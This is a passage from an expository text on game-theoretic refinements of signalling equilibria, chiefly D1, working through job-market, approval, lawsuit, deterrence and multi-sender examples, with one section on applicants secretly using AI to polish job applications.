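2. Suppose the receiver's belief puts all its weight on the remaining types. If some type would gain from m even under the worst response this allows, the equilibrium fails.

Both steps consider only responses that are optimal for the receiver under some belief. Manea illustrates why with a receiver who could also give the sender a million dollars but would never want to. If this response counted, every type would deviate in the hope of getting the money, so the first step would exclude nobody.

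Wolitzky describes the criterion as an implicit speech by the deviating sender: you should believe that I am one of the types that could gain from this message, because otherwise I would have no reason to send it. (Joseph Stiglitz questioned whether this reasoning is consistent, and his objection applies to D1 as well.)

*Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (Zeng, 2025) applies the test to the two-type job market, starting from the equilibrium in which nobody gets education and everyone earns 2 − p. If a worker deviates to an education level m between p and 2p, the low type would get 2 − m at the top wage of 2. This is less than 2 − p, so the first step excludes the low type. The employer must then pay 2, and the high type gets 2 − m/2, which is more than 2 − p, so the pooling equilibrium fails. With p = 1/2, for example, a high type who chooses 0.75 units of education gets 1.625 instead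 of 1.5.

Smaller deviations would not have been enough. A low type who got 0.1 units of education and the top wage would have 1.9, also more than 1.5. Since both types could gain, the intuitive criterion excludes neither. It therefore lets the employer go on believing that anyone with 0.1 units is the low type, but D1 rules out that belief.

### The definition of D1 and how to apply it

The intuitive criterion considers each type separately and excludes those that could not gain from deviating. D1 also compares the types with one another. This comparison comes from *Equilibrium Selection in Signaling Games* (Banks and Sobel, 1987), though Cho and Kreps gave D1 its name.

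Cho and Sobel define two sets for each type t and off-path message m. P(t|m) contains the responses that would make t strictly better off than in equilibrium, and P°(t|m) contains the responses that would leave t exactly as well off. Both sets include only responses that are optimal for the receiver under some belief, though the receiver may randomise if several actions are optimal. After m, the receiver must give type t no weight if there is another type t′ for which

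P(t|m) ∪ P°(t|m) ⊂ P(t′|m), with P(t′|m) not empty.

In words, every response that would make t at least willing to send m would make t′ strictly prefer to send it. If no type could gain from m under any response, D1 does not restrict the receiver's belief after m, and any belief will support the equilibrium.

In practice, the test is a procedure:

1. Fix the equilibrium and write down each type's payoff, u\*(t).
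2. Take a message m that no type sends.
3. For each type, find the responses to m that would give it more than u\*(t) and those that would give it exactly u\*(t).
4. Delete every type that meets the condition above.
5. Find the receiver's optimal responses to beliefs that put weight only on the types that are left.
6. Check whether at least one of these responses gives no type a reason to deviate. If there is none, the equilibrium fails. Otherwise, repeat the procedure for the next unused message.

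The third step is easy when all types rank the responses the same way. Every worker prefers a higher wage, so the wages that would attract type t to m are those above its break-even wage, u\*(t) + m/t. D1 then requires the receiver to attribute the message to the type with the lowest break-even response, as Cho and Sobel point out.

### D1 in the two-type job market

If both types pool at zero education, each gets 2 − p. At education level m, the low type breaks even at a wage of 2 − p + m and the high type at 2 − p + m/2, which is lower for every positive m. When m is between 0 and 2p, the high type's break-even wage is also below 2, the most the employer could be willing to pay. D1 therefore requires the employer to be certain that the worker is the high type, so the employer pays 2. The high type then gets 2 − m/2, which is more than 2 − p, so the equilibrium fails D1.

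This is a severe inference when m is small. With p = 1/2 and m = 0.1, the break-even wages are 1.6 for the low type and 1.55 for the high type. Any wage above 1.6 would attract both types, while a wage between 1.55 and 1.6 would attract only the high type. That narrow range is enough for D1 to exclude the low type entirely. Yet once the employer pays 2, the low type would also gain from deviating, getting 1.9 instead of 1.5.

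Other equilibria fail in a similar way. The table gives one deviation for each kind, again with p = 1/2.

| Equilibrium | Deviation | Low type's break-even wage | High type's break-even wage | Wage under D1 | High type's payoff: equilibrium, deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both types at 0 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.55 | 2 | 1.5, 1.95 |
| Both types at 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.625 | 2 | 1.375, 1.75 |
| High type at 0.75, low type at 0 or 0.75 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.775 | 2 | 1.375, 1.6 |
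| Low type at 0, high type at 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.85 | 2 | 1.25, 1.4 |
| Low type at 0, high type at 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1 | 1.5, 0.75 |

In the first three rows, the two types share an education level. Slightly more education costs the high type less than the low type, so under D1, employers attribute it to the high type. The high type can then raise its wage to 2 at an arbitrarily small extra cost, so no shared level passes D1. In the fourth row, the types already separate, but the high type gets more education than necessary. Under D1, it could cut back without losing the top wage.

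D1 can also count against a worker who deviates. When both types pool at 0.25, the low type saves more than the high type by getting less education. At zero education, the break-even wage is 1.25 for the low type and 1.375 for the high type, so D1 requires the employer to believe that a worker with no education is the low type. The pessimistic belief that supported this equilibrium therefore satisfies D1 for education levels below 0.25 but violates it for levels slightly above.

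The last row of the table is the least-cost separating equilibrium. After any deviation to a level below 1, the low type has the lower break-even wage, so under D1 the employer believes the deviator is the low type and pays 1. Neither type gains. After a deviation above 1, even a wage of 2 would leave both types worse off than in equilibrium, so the employer may believe anything. This equilibrium passes D1, and its outcome is the only one that does. Cho and Sobel extend the result to a much wider class of games.

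### Three types, where the intuitive criterion is too weak

With two types, the intuitive criterion also leaves only the least-cost separating outcome. D1 and the intuitive criterion give different results in a three-type market that Zeng takes from earlier work by George Mailath and colleagues. Productivities are 1, 2 and 3, the corresponding shares of workers are 0.35, 0.20 and 0.45, and education still costs m divided by productivity.

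In one equilibrium, the low and medium types get no education and the high type gets 3.27 units. The wage without education is the average productivity of the low and medium types, (0.35 × 1 + 0.20 × 2)/0.55, or 1.36. The high type earns 3 and keeps 3 − 3.27/3 = 1.91 after the cost of education. A medium type who imitated the high type would keep 3 − 3.27/2 = 1.36, the same as without education, so 3.27 is the lowest level that deters imitation.

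The medium type wants to distinguish itself from the low type, but the intuitive criterion gives it no way to do so. To rule out the low type, a worker must choose a level that would not benefit the low type even at the top wage of 3, which means more than 1.64 units. But the worker might still be medium, so the wage could be as low as 2, and at that wage the medium type gains only if it chose less than 1.27 units. No level meets both conditions. Wolitzky gives the same explanation for why Cho and Kreps's two-type argument fails: a type has to convince the employer that it isn't the lowest type, but cannot count on being mistaken for the highest.

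The high type has no profitable deviation either. Up to 1.64 units of education, the employer may believe the worker is the low type and pay only 1. Between 1.64 and 3.27 units, the employer may believe the worker is the medium type and pay 2, which leaves the high type with less than 1.5 after the cost of education. Both payoffs are below the 1.91 it already gets, so the equilibrium passes the intuitive criterion.

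Now apply D1 to a deviation to 0.5. The break-even wages are:

- 1.36 + 0.5 = 1.86 for the low type
- 1.36 + 0.25 = 1.61 for the medium type
- 1.91 + 0.17 = 2.08 for the high type

Any wage that would make the low or high type willing to deviate would make the medium type strictly better off deviating. Under D1, the employer must therefore attribute the deviation to the medium type and pay 2. The medium type then gets 2 − 0.25 = 1.75 instead of 1.36, so it deviates and the equilibrium fails. Zeng notes that researchers apply D1 more often than the intuitive criterion when there are more than two types, because D1 still selects a single outcome.

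Repeating the intuitive criterion would not have helped. *Fixed-Equilibrium Rationalizability in Signaling Games* (Sobel, Stole and Zapater, 1990) formally sets out the iterated version, in which one first excludes types, then drops the responses that are no longer optimal, and then checks whether more types can be excluded. After a deviation to 2 units, for example, the first round excludes the low type and leaves wages from 2 to 3. The medium and high types could both still gain from a wage of 3, so the second round excludes no other type.

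Wolitzky notes that D1 is also stricter because a single response has to deter every type that considers deviating. Under the intuitive criterion, each type assumes the response that is worst for itself, so different types may assume different responses. Suppose that two types remain after an unexpected message and the receiver can take action X or Y. One type gains if the probability of X is above 0.4, and the other gains if the probability of Y is above 0.4. The equilibrium can pass the intuitive criterion because the first type assumes Y and the second assumes X. It fails D1 because the two probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them must be above 0.4.

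### D1 in the approval game

In the approval game, the agent's type is the state it sees. Project A fits state 1, which has probability 0.6, and project B fits state 2. The agent gets 2 if the project is accepted and fits the state, 1 if it is accepted but doesn't fit, and 0 if it is rejected.

The first equilibrium to test is the one in which the agent always proposes A and the principal would reject B. The agent gets 2 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. If the principal would instead accept an unexpected proposal of B with probability r, the agent would get r from proposing B in state 1, which is always less than 2. In state 2, it would get 2r, which is more than 1 if r is above 1/2. D1 therefore excludes state 1, so the principal must be certain that B fits and accept it. The agent then proposes B in state 2, and the equilibrium fails. The intuitive criterion would also eliminate this equilibrium,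 because the agent in state 1 cannot gain from B under any response.

D1 does not remove the worse equilibrium, in which the agent always proposes B and the principal rejects everything. The agent gets 0 in both states. If the principal accepted A with probability r, the agent would get 2r in state 1 and r in state 2. Any positive r would therefore attract the agent in both states, and at r = 0 the agent breaks even in both. In Cho and Sobel's notation,

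P(1|A) = P(2|A) = (0, 1] and P°(1|A) = P°(2|A) = {0}.

D1 would exclude state 2 only if every response in [0, 1] were strictly better for the agent in state 1, but rejection is not. The principal may therefore still believe that A probably doesn't fit, and reject it. The agent would gain twice as much in state 1 as in state 2 whenever r is positive, but this doesn't matter because D1 compares which responses would attract each type, not how much each type would gain.

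D1 has even less to test in the version of this deadlock where the agent always proposes A in state 2 and tosses a coin to choose between A and B in state 1. The agent uses both proposals, so Bayes' rule determines every belief.

Both versions of the deadlock depend on a rejected proposal costing the agent nothing. Suppose instead that preparing a proposal costs the agent 0.01 for B and 0.03 for A. If the agent always proposes B and the principal rejects it, the agent gets −0.01. Switching to A costs an extra 0.02, so the agent breaks even if the principal accepts A with probability 0.01 in state 1 or 0.02 in state 2. Any acceptance probability that makes the agent willing to switch in state 2 makes switching strictly better in state 1, so D1 excludes state 2 when the principal sees A. The principal must therefore accept A, and the deadlock ends because the agent proposes A in state 1 for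 a payoff of 1.97.

If A instead costs less to propose, the agent would switch to A even if it expected a rejection. It would then propose A in both states, and the principal would accept because A fits with probability 0.6. The coin-toss version disappears too, since the agent will not choose the more costly of two proposals that are both certain to be rejected. So with any small difference in costs, D1 leaves only the equilibrium in which the agent proposes the fitting project and the principal accepts. If the costs are equal, for example 0.01 each, the agent breaks even at r = 0 in both states, and the deadlock passes D1 again.

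### Forward induction

These tests are based on forward induction, the idea that a player who sees an unexpected move should treat it as a deliberate choice and consider what could have made it worthwhile. In a sequential equilibrium, players instead treat unexpected moves as mistakes.

One of Manea's examples has no types. Player 1 can stay out, which gives both players 2, or enter a game in which both simultaneously choose T or W. If player 1 chooses T and player 2 chooses W, player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 1. If player 1 chooses W and player 2 chooses T, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 3. Otherwise both get 0. In one equilibrium, player 1 stays out because player 2 would choose T if player 1 entered. But entering and choosing W would give player 1 at most 1, which is less than the 2 from staying out. If player 1 enters, player 2 should therefore expect T and respond with W. Player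 1 would then get 3, and so should enter. This reasoning is an example of forward induction, which Manea notes has no single rigorous definition.

In a signalling game, the receiver can use the same reasoning to infer something about the sender's type. Sobel, Stole and Zapater model this with a game in which each type can either take its equilibrium payoff for certain or give it up and send an unused message, after which the receiver responds as in the original game. They then repeatedly delete strategies that are not optimal under any reasonable expectation.

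Sobel and colleagues prove that the procedure is equivalent to the iterated intuitive criterion when different types may expect different responses. If all types must expect the same response, the procedure deletes more strategies, and testing the unused messages one at a time gives a slightly weaker version of Banks and Sobel's divinity.

D1 also compares types at the same response, which is why it could exclude the low type after only 0.1 units of education. At any given wage, the high type is more willing to deviate. But if the low type expected a wage of 1.9 and the high type expected 1.5, only the low type would deviate. Banks and Sobel acknowledge that two types could hold different expectations, and explicitly assume that they share the same one. This assumption is most plausible when the sender has a good idea of how the receiver would react, and least plausible when nobody has ever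 tried the message.

### Weaker and stronger criteria

Banks and Sobel illustrate divinity with a lawsuit. A defendant, who is equally likely to be negligent or not, offers to settle for 3 or 5. If the plaintiff refuses, the case goes to court, which costs a negligent defendant 11 and an innocent one 6. In court, the plaintiff gets 5 from a negligent defendant and nothing from an innocent one.

In one equilibrium, every defendant offers 5 because the plaintiff would refuse 3. To refuse 3, the plaintiff must believe that a defendant who offers it is negligent with probability at least 3/5. The intuitive criterion permits this belief because both types of defendant would gain if the plaintiff accepted 3. But the innocent defendant would lose less at trial, and so would offer 3 if the chance of acceptance were above 1/3, whereas the negligent defendant would need a chance above 3/4.

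Under divinity, the plaintiff works out which types of defendant would make the low offer at each chance of acceptance they might expect. If that chance is between 1/3 and 3/4, only an innocent defendant would make it. Above 3/4, both types would, and the plaintiff's belief stays at the prior. The plaintiff therefore never thinks negligence is more likely than 1/2, so the plaintiff accepts 3 and the equilibrium fails. D1 is stricter and requires the plaintiff to be certain that the defendant is innocent, but the outcome in this game is the same.

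Suppose both types in the job market pool at zero education and p = 1/2. If an employer sees 0.1 units of education, divinity allows it to keep the prior belief and pay 1.5, which deters both types from deviating, but D1 requires a wage of 2. The pooling equilibrium still fails divinity, but only because of larger deviations that the low type could not profit from.

From weakest to strongest, the main conditions are:

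| Condition | What it requires after an unused message |
|---|---|
| Intuitive criterion | No weight on a type that could not gain from any response |
| Divinity | No increase in a type's weight relative to another type that gains from every response the first would accept |
| D1 | No weight on a type if some other type strictly gains from every response the first would accept |
| Universal divinity | No weight on a type if every response it would accept makes some other type strictly gain, even if it is not always the same one |
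| Never-weak-best-response (NWBR) | No weight on a type if every response at which it exactly breaks even makes some other type strictly gain |
| Strategic stability | After any small perturbation of the players' strategies, an equilibrium close to the original must still exist |

Banks and Sobel also introduced universal divinity. The table uses Cho and Sobel's definition, while Manea calls that condition D2 and reserves the name universal divinity for applying it repeatedly.

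A hiring game of Wolitzky's shows what universal divinity adds to D1. A firm of high, medium or low quality decides whether to hire a worker, who then chooses how hard to work and wants to match effort to the firm's quality. The firm gets 0 if it doesn't hire. If it does, its payoff is:

| Firm's quality | High effort | Medium effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 16 | 1 | −2 |
| Medium | 8 | 6 | −4 |
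| Low | 4 | 1 | −1 |

In one equilibrium, no firm hires because the worker would conclude that any firm that hires is of low quality and respond with low effort. D1 excludes the low-quality firm only if a single other type gains whenever the low-quality firm is willing to hire. Neither the medium-quality nor the high-quality firm does. If the worker chooses high effort with probability 0.2 and low effort otherwise, the low-quality firm breaks even, the high-quality firm gains and the medium-quality firm loses. If the worker is equally likely to choose medium or low effort, the low-quality firm again breaks even, but the medium-quality firm gains and the high-quality firm loses. The equilibrium therefore passes D1. However, at least one of the other two types strictly gains whenever the low-quality firm is willing to hire, so universal divinity and NWBR exclude the low-quality firm. The worker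 then makes at least a medium effort, and firms want to hire.

NWBR is stronger still, but it sometimes rejects equilibria for odd reasons. Cho and Sobel describe an example by Cho and Kreps in which an equilibrium fails NWBR only because a type the test has already excluded would want to deviate once the receiver stopped considering that type.

These differences disappear if all types rank the receiver's responses, including randomised ones, in the same way. Cho and Sobel call such games monotonic and prove that D1, universal divinity and NWBR are equivalent in them. The hiring game is not monotonic, because the high- and medium-quality firms disagree about which of the two randomised responses is better.

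Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens proposed strategic stability in 1986. Banks and Sobel drew on it to justify restrictions on beliefs, as did Cho and Kreps. Almost every finite signalling game has a stable outcome, and every stable outcome passes weaker tests such as D1, so almost all of these games have an equilibrium that satisfies D1. Theorists still prefer to work with D1. Sobel notes that the complete theory of stability covers only finite games, which leaves out a job market where education can take any value.

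Cho and Sobel also prove that D1 is equivalent to strategic stability in finite monotonic games, except for knife-edge payoffs. The approval game is monotonic because the agent always prefers a higher chance of acceptance. However, it has knife-edge payoffs, since a rejected agent gets exactly 0 from either proposal. The equilibrium in which the principal always rejects satisfies D1, universal divinity and NWBR, but is not stable.

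To see why, let both players make rare mistakes, with the agent equally prone to them in both states. The principal now accepts each proposal at least occasionally, so the agent is no longer indifferent:

- If A's chance of acceptance is more than half of B's, the agent proposes A in state 1. At least about 60% of the proposals of A then fit, and the principal wants to accept them.
- If A's chance is less than half of B's, the agent proposes B in both states. A arrives only by mistake, and 60% of these mistakes occur in state 1, so the principal again wants to accept.
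- If A's chance is exactly half of B's, the agent may propose either project in state 1 but still proposes B in state 2. A is then at least 60% likely to fit.

In each case, the principal would rather accept A than reject it. No equilibrium of the perturbed game is close to the one in which the principal rejects everything.

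## When does D1 leave a single outcome, and which one?

D1 leaves one outcome in the two-type job market but cannot remove the deadlock in the approval game when every rejected proposal leaves the agent with the same payoff. Cho and Sobel identified conditions under which D1 also leaves one outcome in signalling games with any finite number of types. Many applied papers rely on their result when they impose D1 and then analyse a single equilibrium.

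### The conditions

Signals and responses can take any value in an interval, and payoffs vary continuously with both. The theorem then rests on three assumptions:

1. **All types like higher responses.** Every worker prefers a higher wage, whatever their productivity.
2. **Better types earn better responses.** The receiver has exactly one best response to each belief, and it rises when the belief shifts towards higher types.
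3. **Single crossing.** If a lower type is willing to move from one signal and its response to a higher signal and its response, every higher type strictly prefers to move. In the job market this holds because each unit of education costs 1/t, which falls with productivity.

Under these assumptions, two types can share a signal in a D1 equilibrium only if it is the highest one available, and each type's payoff is the same in every D1 equilibrium. If the signal is a single number and a mild regularity condition holds, the outcome is also unique. All types separate if the second-highest type would rather be taken for the lowest type than send the highest signal and be taken for the highest type.

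### Why types cannot share a signal below the highest

The first step of the proof shows that D1 makes the receiver's beliefs rise with the signal. Suppose that type t′ sends m in equilibrium and gets the response a. Take a higher signal m′, a response a′ to it, and a lower type t that would be willing to deviate to m′ if it expected a′. Type t does at least as well in equilibrium as it would by sending m and getting a, so it must like m′ with a′ at least as much as m with a. By single crossing, t′ then strictly prefers m′ with a′ to m with a, its equilibrium outcome. Every response that makes t willing to deviate therefore makes t′ strictly gain. Since this holds for any type t below t′, D1 excludes all of them from the receiver's beliefs after m′.

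Suppose that several types share a signal m, and let t′ be the highest of them. The receiver's response to m reflects the mixture, so it is lower than the response t′ would get if recognised. If t′ sends a slightly higher signal, D1 requires the receiver to believe that the sender is t′ or better. The response jumps while the signalling cost barely changes, so t′ gains by deviating and the equilibrium fails D1. The only exception is when no higher signal exists.

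### Building the Riley outcome

We can build the surviving equilibrium one type at a time, starting with the lowest. The lowest type chooses the signal it likes best when the receiver recognises its type. Each higher type then chooses the signal it likes best among those that no lower type would want to copy.

In the job market with productivities 1, 2 and 3, the low type gets no education and the medium type gets 1 unit, as in the two-type market. The high type earns 3 and gets just enough education, m, to keep the other types from copying it. The low type will not copy it if 3 − m ≤ 1, which requires at least 2 units. The medium type will not copy it if 3 − m/2 ≤ 1.5, which requires at least 3 units, so the high type gets 3.

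| Type | Education | Wage | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| High | 3 | 3 | 2 |

No separating equilibrium gives any type more than this, because every separating equilibrium must satisfy the constraints used in the construction. The calculation doesn't depend on the shares of the three types, which is one reason some theorists doubt the outcome as a prediction.

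### Signals with a ceiling

If signals have an upper limit, the construction needs another step, in which each type in turn compares its best separating signal with joining all the higher types at the limit.

Suppose workers in the two-type market can get at most c units of education, and half of them are low types. If c is at least 1, the Riley outcome is still available. If c is below 1/2, everyone gets c units and earns 1.5, since low types keep 1.5 − c, more than the 1 they would keep without education. If c is between 1/2 and 1, high types choose c and low types randomise between c and no education, as in the semi-separating equilibria described earlier.

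The high type gets 1.5 − c/2 when everyone pools and 1 + c/2 when low types randomise. Its payoff is lowest, at 1.25, when the ceiling c is 1/2, so lowering the ceiling can help or hurt it.

Cho and Sobel's example has three equally likely sender types, worth 1, 2 and k to the receiver, whose response equals the sender's expected value. The sender chooses the levels of two signals, each between 0 and 1. Each unit of the first signal lowers the payoff of the lowest type by 1, the middle type by 1/2 and the top type by 1/10. For the second signal, the reductions are 1, 1/4 and 1/5.

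| Value of k | Lowest type | Middle type | Top type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 2.5 | neither signal | second signal in full | first in full, some of the second |
| 2.5 to 3 | neither signal | randomises between the second in full and both in full | both in full |
| 3 to 4 | neither signal | both in full | both in full |
| 4 to 6 | randomises between neither and both in full | both in full | both in full |
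| Above 6 | both in full | both in full | both in full |

As k rises, imitating the top type becomes more attractive, but the top type cannot respond by signalling more. The first row also shows that a better type need not send more of every signal. At k = 2.4, the top type sends 0.6 of the second signal and the middle type sends 1, because the second signal costs the middle type less than the first.

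Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, study a ceiling in a model of international conflict. A defender holds something that a challenger wants. Only the defender knows whether it has high resolve and would fight an attack, or low resolve and would back down. It can signal resolve by burning money, for instance on military exercises, or by creating audience costs, which it bears only if the challenger attacks and it backs down. A public threat that puts a leader's reputation at stake can create such costs.

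In one numerical example, the object is worth 0.8 to a low-resolve defender, and a defender known to have high resolve deters 40% of challengers. A low-resolve defender would therefore gain 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 by being taken for a high-resolve one. If the defender can burn any amount, the high-resolve type burns 0.32 and the low-resolve type burns nothing, which is the Riley outcome.

Audience costs must be larger to have the same effect, because a bluffer pays them only in the 60% of cases where deterrence fails. The types separate if the defender can create an audience cost of at least 0.32/0.6, or about 0.53. Suppose that it can create at most 0.2. Both types' incentives then lead to the ceiling:

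- A bluff at the ceiling breaks even if it deters 20% of challengers, since 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.8 × 0.2. With the example's other parameters, this happens when challengers think the defender has high resolve with probability 5/7.
- If half of defenders have high resolve, all of these go to the ceiling and 40% of the low-resolve ones join them.
- If more than 5/7 have high resolve, every defender goes to the ceiling.

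As in the job market, lowering the ceiling can raise the defender's expected payoff. If both types already pool at the ceiling, lowering it makes the signal no less informative and reduces what bluffers lose when challengers attack.

D1 still leaves some choices open in this model. A high-resolve defender always fights, so it never incurs the audience cost it creates and is indifferent between setting that cost at 0.55 or 0.6. When the defender burns money, the low-resolve type is indifferent about burning 0.32. Sawada and colleagues therefore select the D1 equilibrium with the highest expected payoff for the defender, who is the sender here. They regard this selection as technical in the burning-money case, where it makes the low-resolve type separate when indifferent. Without it, the high-resolve type would have to burn slightly more.

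Most of the cost of signalling in this example arises because the defender cannot commit. If it could commit to a rule for burning money before learning its own resolve, perhaps through legislation, neither type could depart from the rule to imitate the other, so the two types would only have to burn different amounts. If the smallest positive amount it can burn is 0.1 and 80% of defenders have high resolve, the best rule makes the low-resolve type burn 0.1 and the high-resolve type burn nothing, so burning money signals low resolve. The average outlay falls from 0.256 to 0.02.

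### Existence

The proof that types cannot share a signal eliminates equilibria but doesn't show that any remain. The theory of strategic stability guarantees that at least one remains in almost all finite games, but it doesn't cover a continuum of signals, and finite results often fail to carry over to infinite games. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (2026) notes that a game of incomplete information with a continuum of types may have no equilibrium, not even an approximate one, even if each player has only finitely many actions.

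Cho and Sobel therefore prove existence by constructing an equilibrium. They take the payoffs from the inductive procedure, attribute each unused signal to the type with the lowest break-even response, as D1 requires, and check that no type wants to deviate. In the three-type market, for example, 2 units of education is an unused signal. The break-even wages are 3 for the low type, 2.5 for the medium type and 2.67 for the high type, so the employer attributes the signal to the medium type and pays 2. No type deviates, because this wage is below all three break-even wages.

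The check is easy with only one kind of signal, because the employer can attribute any level between two types' equilibrium choices to the lower type. The general proof is difficult mostly because it allows several signals, and better types may send less of some of them.

### Why D1 and strategic stability coincide

In finite monotonic games, where all types rank the receiver's responses the same way, D1 is equivalent to strategic stability even without single crossing.

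The job market with education and wages on a fine grid shows why the two coincide. Suppose that in the Riley outcome for two types, workers occasionally choose 0.5 units of education by mistake, and nine in ten of those who do are high types. An employer who knew this would pay 1.9, which is above the break-even wages of both the low type (1.5) and the high type (1.75). But low types would then choose 0.5 deliberately. Once low types make up half of the workers at that level, the wage is 1.5, so low types are indifferent and high types prefer their original level. This takes only eight extra low types for every ten mistakes, so if mistakes are rare, the new equilibrium is very close to the original.

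Now suppose both types pool at zero education, in equal shares, and some workers choose 0.1 units by mistake. The break-even wages at 0.1 units are 1.6 for the low type and 1.55 for the high type. If only high types make the mistake, the wage at 0.1 units is 2. It can fall only if low types also choose 0.1 units, but they stop doing so when it reaches 1.6. At that wage, every high type strictly prefers 0.1 units to none. No equilibrium remains close to the original, so the pooling outcome is not stable.

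The general proof follows the same reasoning. As the receiver's response to an unused signal improves, the first types to become willing to send it are those that D1 allows the receiver to consider. If a belief that the sender is one of these types would deter everyone, these types can deviate just often enough to lower the receiver's response to a level that deters the rest. This works for any pattern of mistakes.

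### Coarse signals and coarse responses

Stability doesn't guarantee a unique outcome. The argument against pooling needs a slightly higher signal, which may not exist if signals come in large steps.

Suppose that workers can get either no education or one full unit, and that a quarter of them are low types. If nobody gets educated, everyone earns 1.75. A high type who got the unit would net only 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 even if employers recognized the type, so the pooling equilibrium satisfies D1. The separating equilibrium also satisfies D1. In a third equilibrium, a third of the high types skip education, which makes the wage without it 1.5 and leaves high types indifferent. Cho and Sobel give a similar example with three equilibria, all of them strategically stable when the set of responses is also finite.

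When the receiver's responses are coarse, D1 can leave many outcomes. Suppose an employer can only hire or reject, and hires anyone who is at least as likely to be a high type as a low one. If both types are equally common and get the same education, the employer hires them all. A high type gains nothing from more education, because the employer has nothing better to offer. Under D1, the employer takes anyone with less education for a low type and rejects them. A range of pooling levels therefore survives.

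### When types rank responses differently

D1 sometimes leaves a single outcome even when not all types like higher responses. In a lawsuit model by Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde, a plaintiff who knows the true damages makes a settlement demand, and the defendant accepts or goes to trial. A plaintiff wants the defendant to accept only if the demand exceeds what a trial would bring, so plaintiffs with different damages disagree about whether they want a low demand accepted. Cho and Sobel show that D1 leaves a single outcome in this model, much like the Riley outcome. The types disagree only about demands too low to matter, and single crossing holds for all other demands.

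### When single crossing fails

Single crossing is harder to do without. In a model by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, an incumbent firm's output signals its costs to a potential entrant, and single crossing may fail at high levels of output. Cho and Sobel report that one can construct a version of this model in which the only D1 equilibrium is a pooling one and the incumbent, whatever its costs, prefers it to every separating equilibrium.

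Single crossing can also fail when the signal is an experiment. In *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender*, Jiang (2024) models a sender who has some private evidence about whether a state is good or bad, then runs a public test to persuade a receiver to act. A drug company, for example, might run a trial after seeing its own laboratory results. Sender types differ in how optimistic they are. More informative tests cost more, and the cost may also depend on whether the news is good or bad. Bad news is expensive for a drug company that must treat the patients its drug fails to cure, while good news is expensive for an entrepreneur who pays engineers a bonus for each feature that works.

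If good news isn't much more expensive than bad news, optimistic types are more willing to run informative tests. D1 then leaves one outcome, in which each type that runs a test chooses a different one. If good news is expensive enough, a more informative test is especially costly for optimistic types, because they expect more good news. The indifference curves of two types can then cross up to three times.

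Jiang identifies which pooling equilibria survive in this case. If two types trade off a test's chance of success in the good state against its chance in the bad state at different marginal rates, some small change to the test attracts only the more optimistic type, so D1 rules out their sharing that test. Types can share a test only if their indifference curves are tangent there and the more optimistic type's curve bends more sharply, so that any small change that attracts this type also attracts the other. A second condition ensures that no large change attracts the more optimistic type alone.

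If any pooling outcomes pass both conditions, a continuum of them generally does. In one of these outcomes, the sender runs a less informative test than a sender without private evidence would, so private information can reduce what the receiver learns. This does not happen when single crossing holds.

### An application: written work with AI assistance

*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) applies D1 to job applicants who may secretly use AI to improve a written application. AI saves weaker applicants more effort, so they start using it at a lower quality. Over some range, a weak applicant using AI can improve the application with less effort than a strong applicant who still writes unaided.

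The job market can illustrate the effect with made-up numbers. Let m be the quality of the application, with the same costs as before, and let a quarter of applicants be low types. For a fee of 0.32, an applicant can buy a tool that reduces the cost per unit to 0.2 for the low type and 0.1 for the high type. The low type finds this worthwhile from a quality of 0.4, and the high type from 0.8. Suppose that everyone submits quality 0.4 and earns 1.75, which leaves the low type with 1.35 and the high type with 1.55. Now consider a deviation to 0.5:

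| | Low type's break-even wage | High type's break-even wage | Type that D1 selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 1.85 | 1.80 | high |
| With the tool | 1.77 | 1.80 | low |

With the tool, employers attribute a slightly better application to a low type, so a high type can no longer use one to break away from the pool. The high type would need a quality above 2 to regain its cost advantage. That would cost it more than 0.32 extra, but being recognised as a high type would raise its wage by only 0.25. The pooling equilibrium therefore satisfies D1.

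The Riley outcome also satisfies D1 in this example, but it now requires a quality of 3.4 instead of 1. The high type keeps 1.34, compared with 1.5 without the tool. At other prices, the Riley outcome can fail D1, and for some offers low types randomise in every equilibrium that passes. Since D1 may leave more than one outcome, Vaccari also discards any outcome if another survivor is at least as good for both types and better for one, which leaves pooling in this example.

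Applicants in the full model can also provide evidence that AI cannot easily produce, such as a supervised work trial of limited length. As with pooling at the highest signal, two types can share a signal only if it includes a trial of the maximum length, because otherwise the high type could distinguish itself with a slightly longer trial.

Cho and Sobel's equivalence between D1 and strategic stability holds for finite games, but quality in Vaccari's model is continuous. Vaccari therefore does not claim that the outcomes that survive D1 are stable. Vaccari also does not claim that pooling would pass the stronger NWBR test. Although real choices come in discrete steps, one would still have to show that the equilibria of the finite games converge to the one in question.

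### Several senders

Vida, Honryo and Āzacis (2026), in *Simple forward induction in monotonic multi-sender signaling games*, study games in which several senders know the same thing and signal at the same time. D1 is too weak in these games because the receiver may suspect that more than one sender has deviated. In their example, twins always share a mood and wear red hoodies when it is good and blue ones when it is bad. If their mother sees one twin in blue and the other in green, the natural conclusion is that the mood is bad and one twin has deviated. But standard forward induction also allows her to believe that the mood is good and both twins have deviated.

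Such beliefs can support odd equilibria. In another of their examples, two firms know whether the industry's unit cost is 0 or 1, and a potential entrant sees only their prices. The entrant competes harder the more likely it thinks the low cost is. If the entrant knew the cost, both firms would charge 2 when it was low and 3 when it was high. Yet in one equilibrium, high-cost firms charge 2.8 and 2.9. The first firm could raise its profit from 3.78 to 3.80 by charging 2.95, but the entrant would then conclude that costs are low and that both firms have departed from their usual price of 2. This belief survives forward induction, even though the second firm is still charging its equilibrium price for high costs.

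Vida and colleagues also require the receiver to blame only one sender whenever a single deviation can explain what happened. After seeing prices of 2.95 and 2.9, the entrant must then trust the second firm's price and infer that costs are high. The first firm therefore deviates, so the equilibrium fails.

Combining this requirement with D1 leaves a unique outcome under conditions close to Cho and Sobel's, plus some assumptions about how the senders' choices affect one another. All types separate, but the senders signal as they would if the receiver already knew their type. A single sender often has to signal more than this to deter imitation by other types. With two senders, neither can mislead the receiver alone, because the other's signal reveals the true type. The result depends on the senders having exactly the same information.

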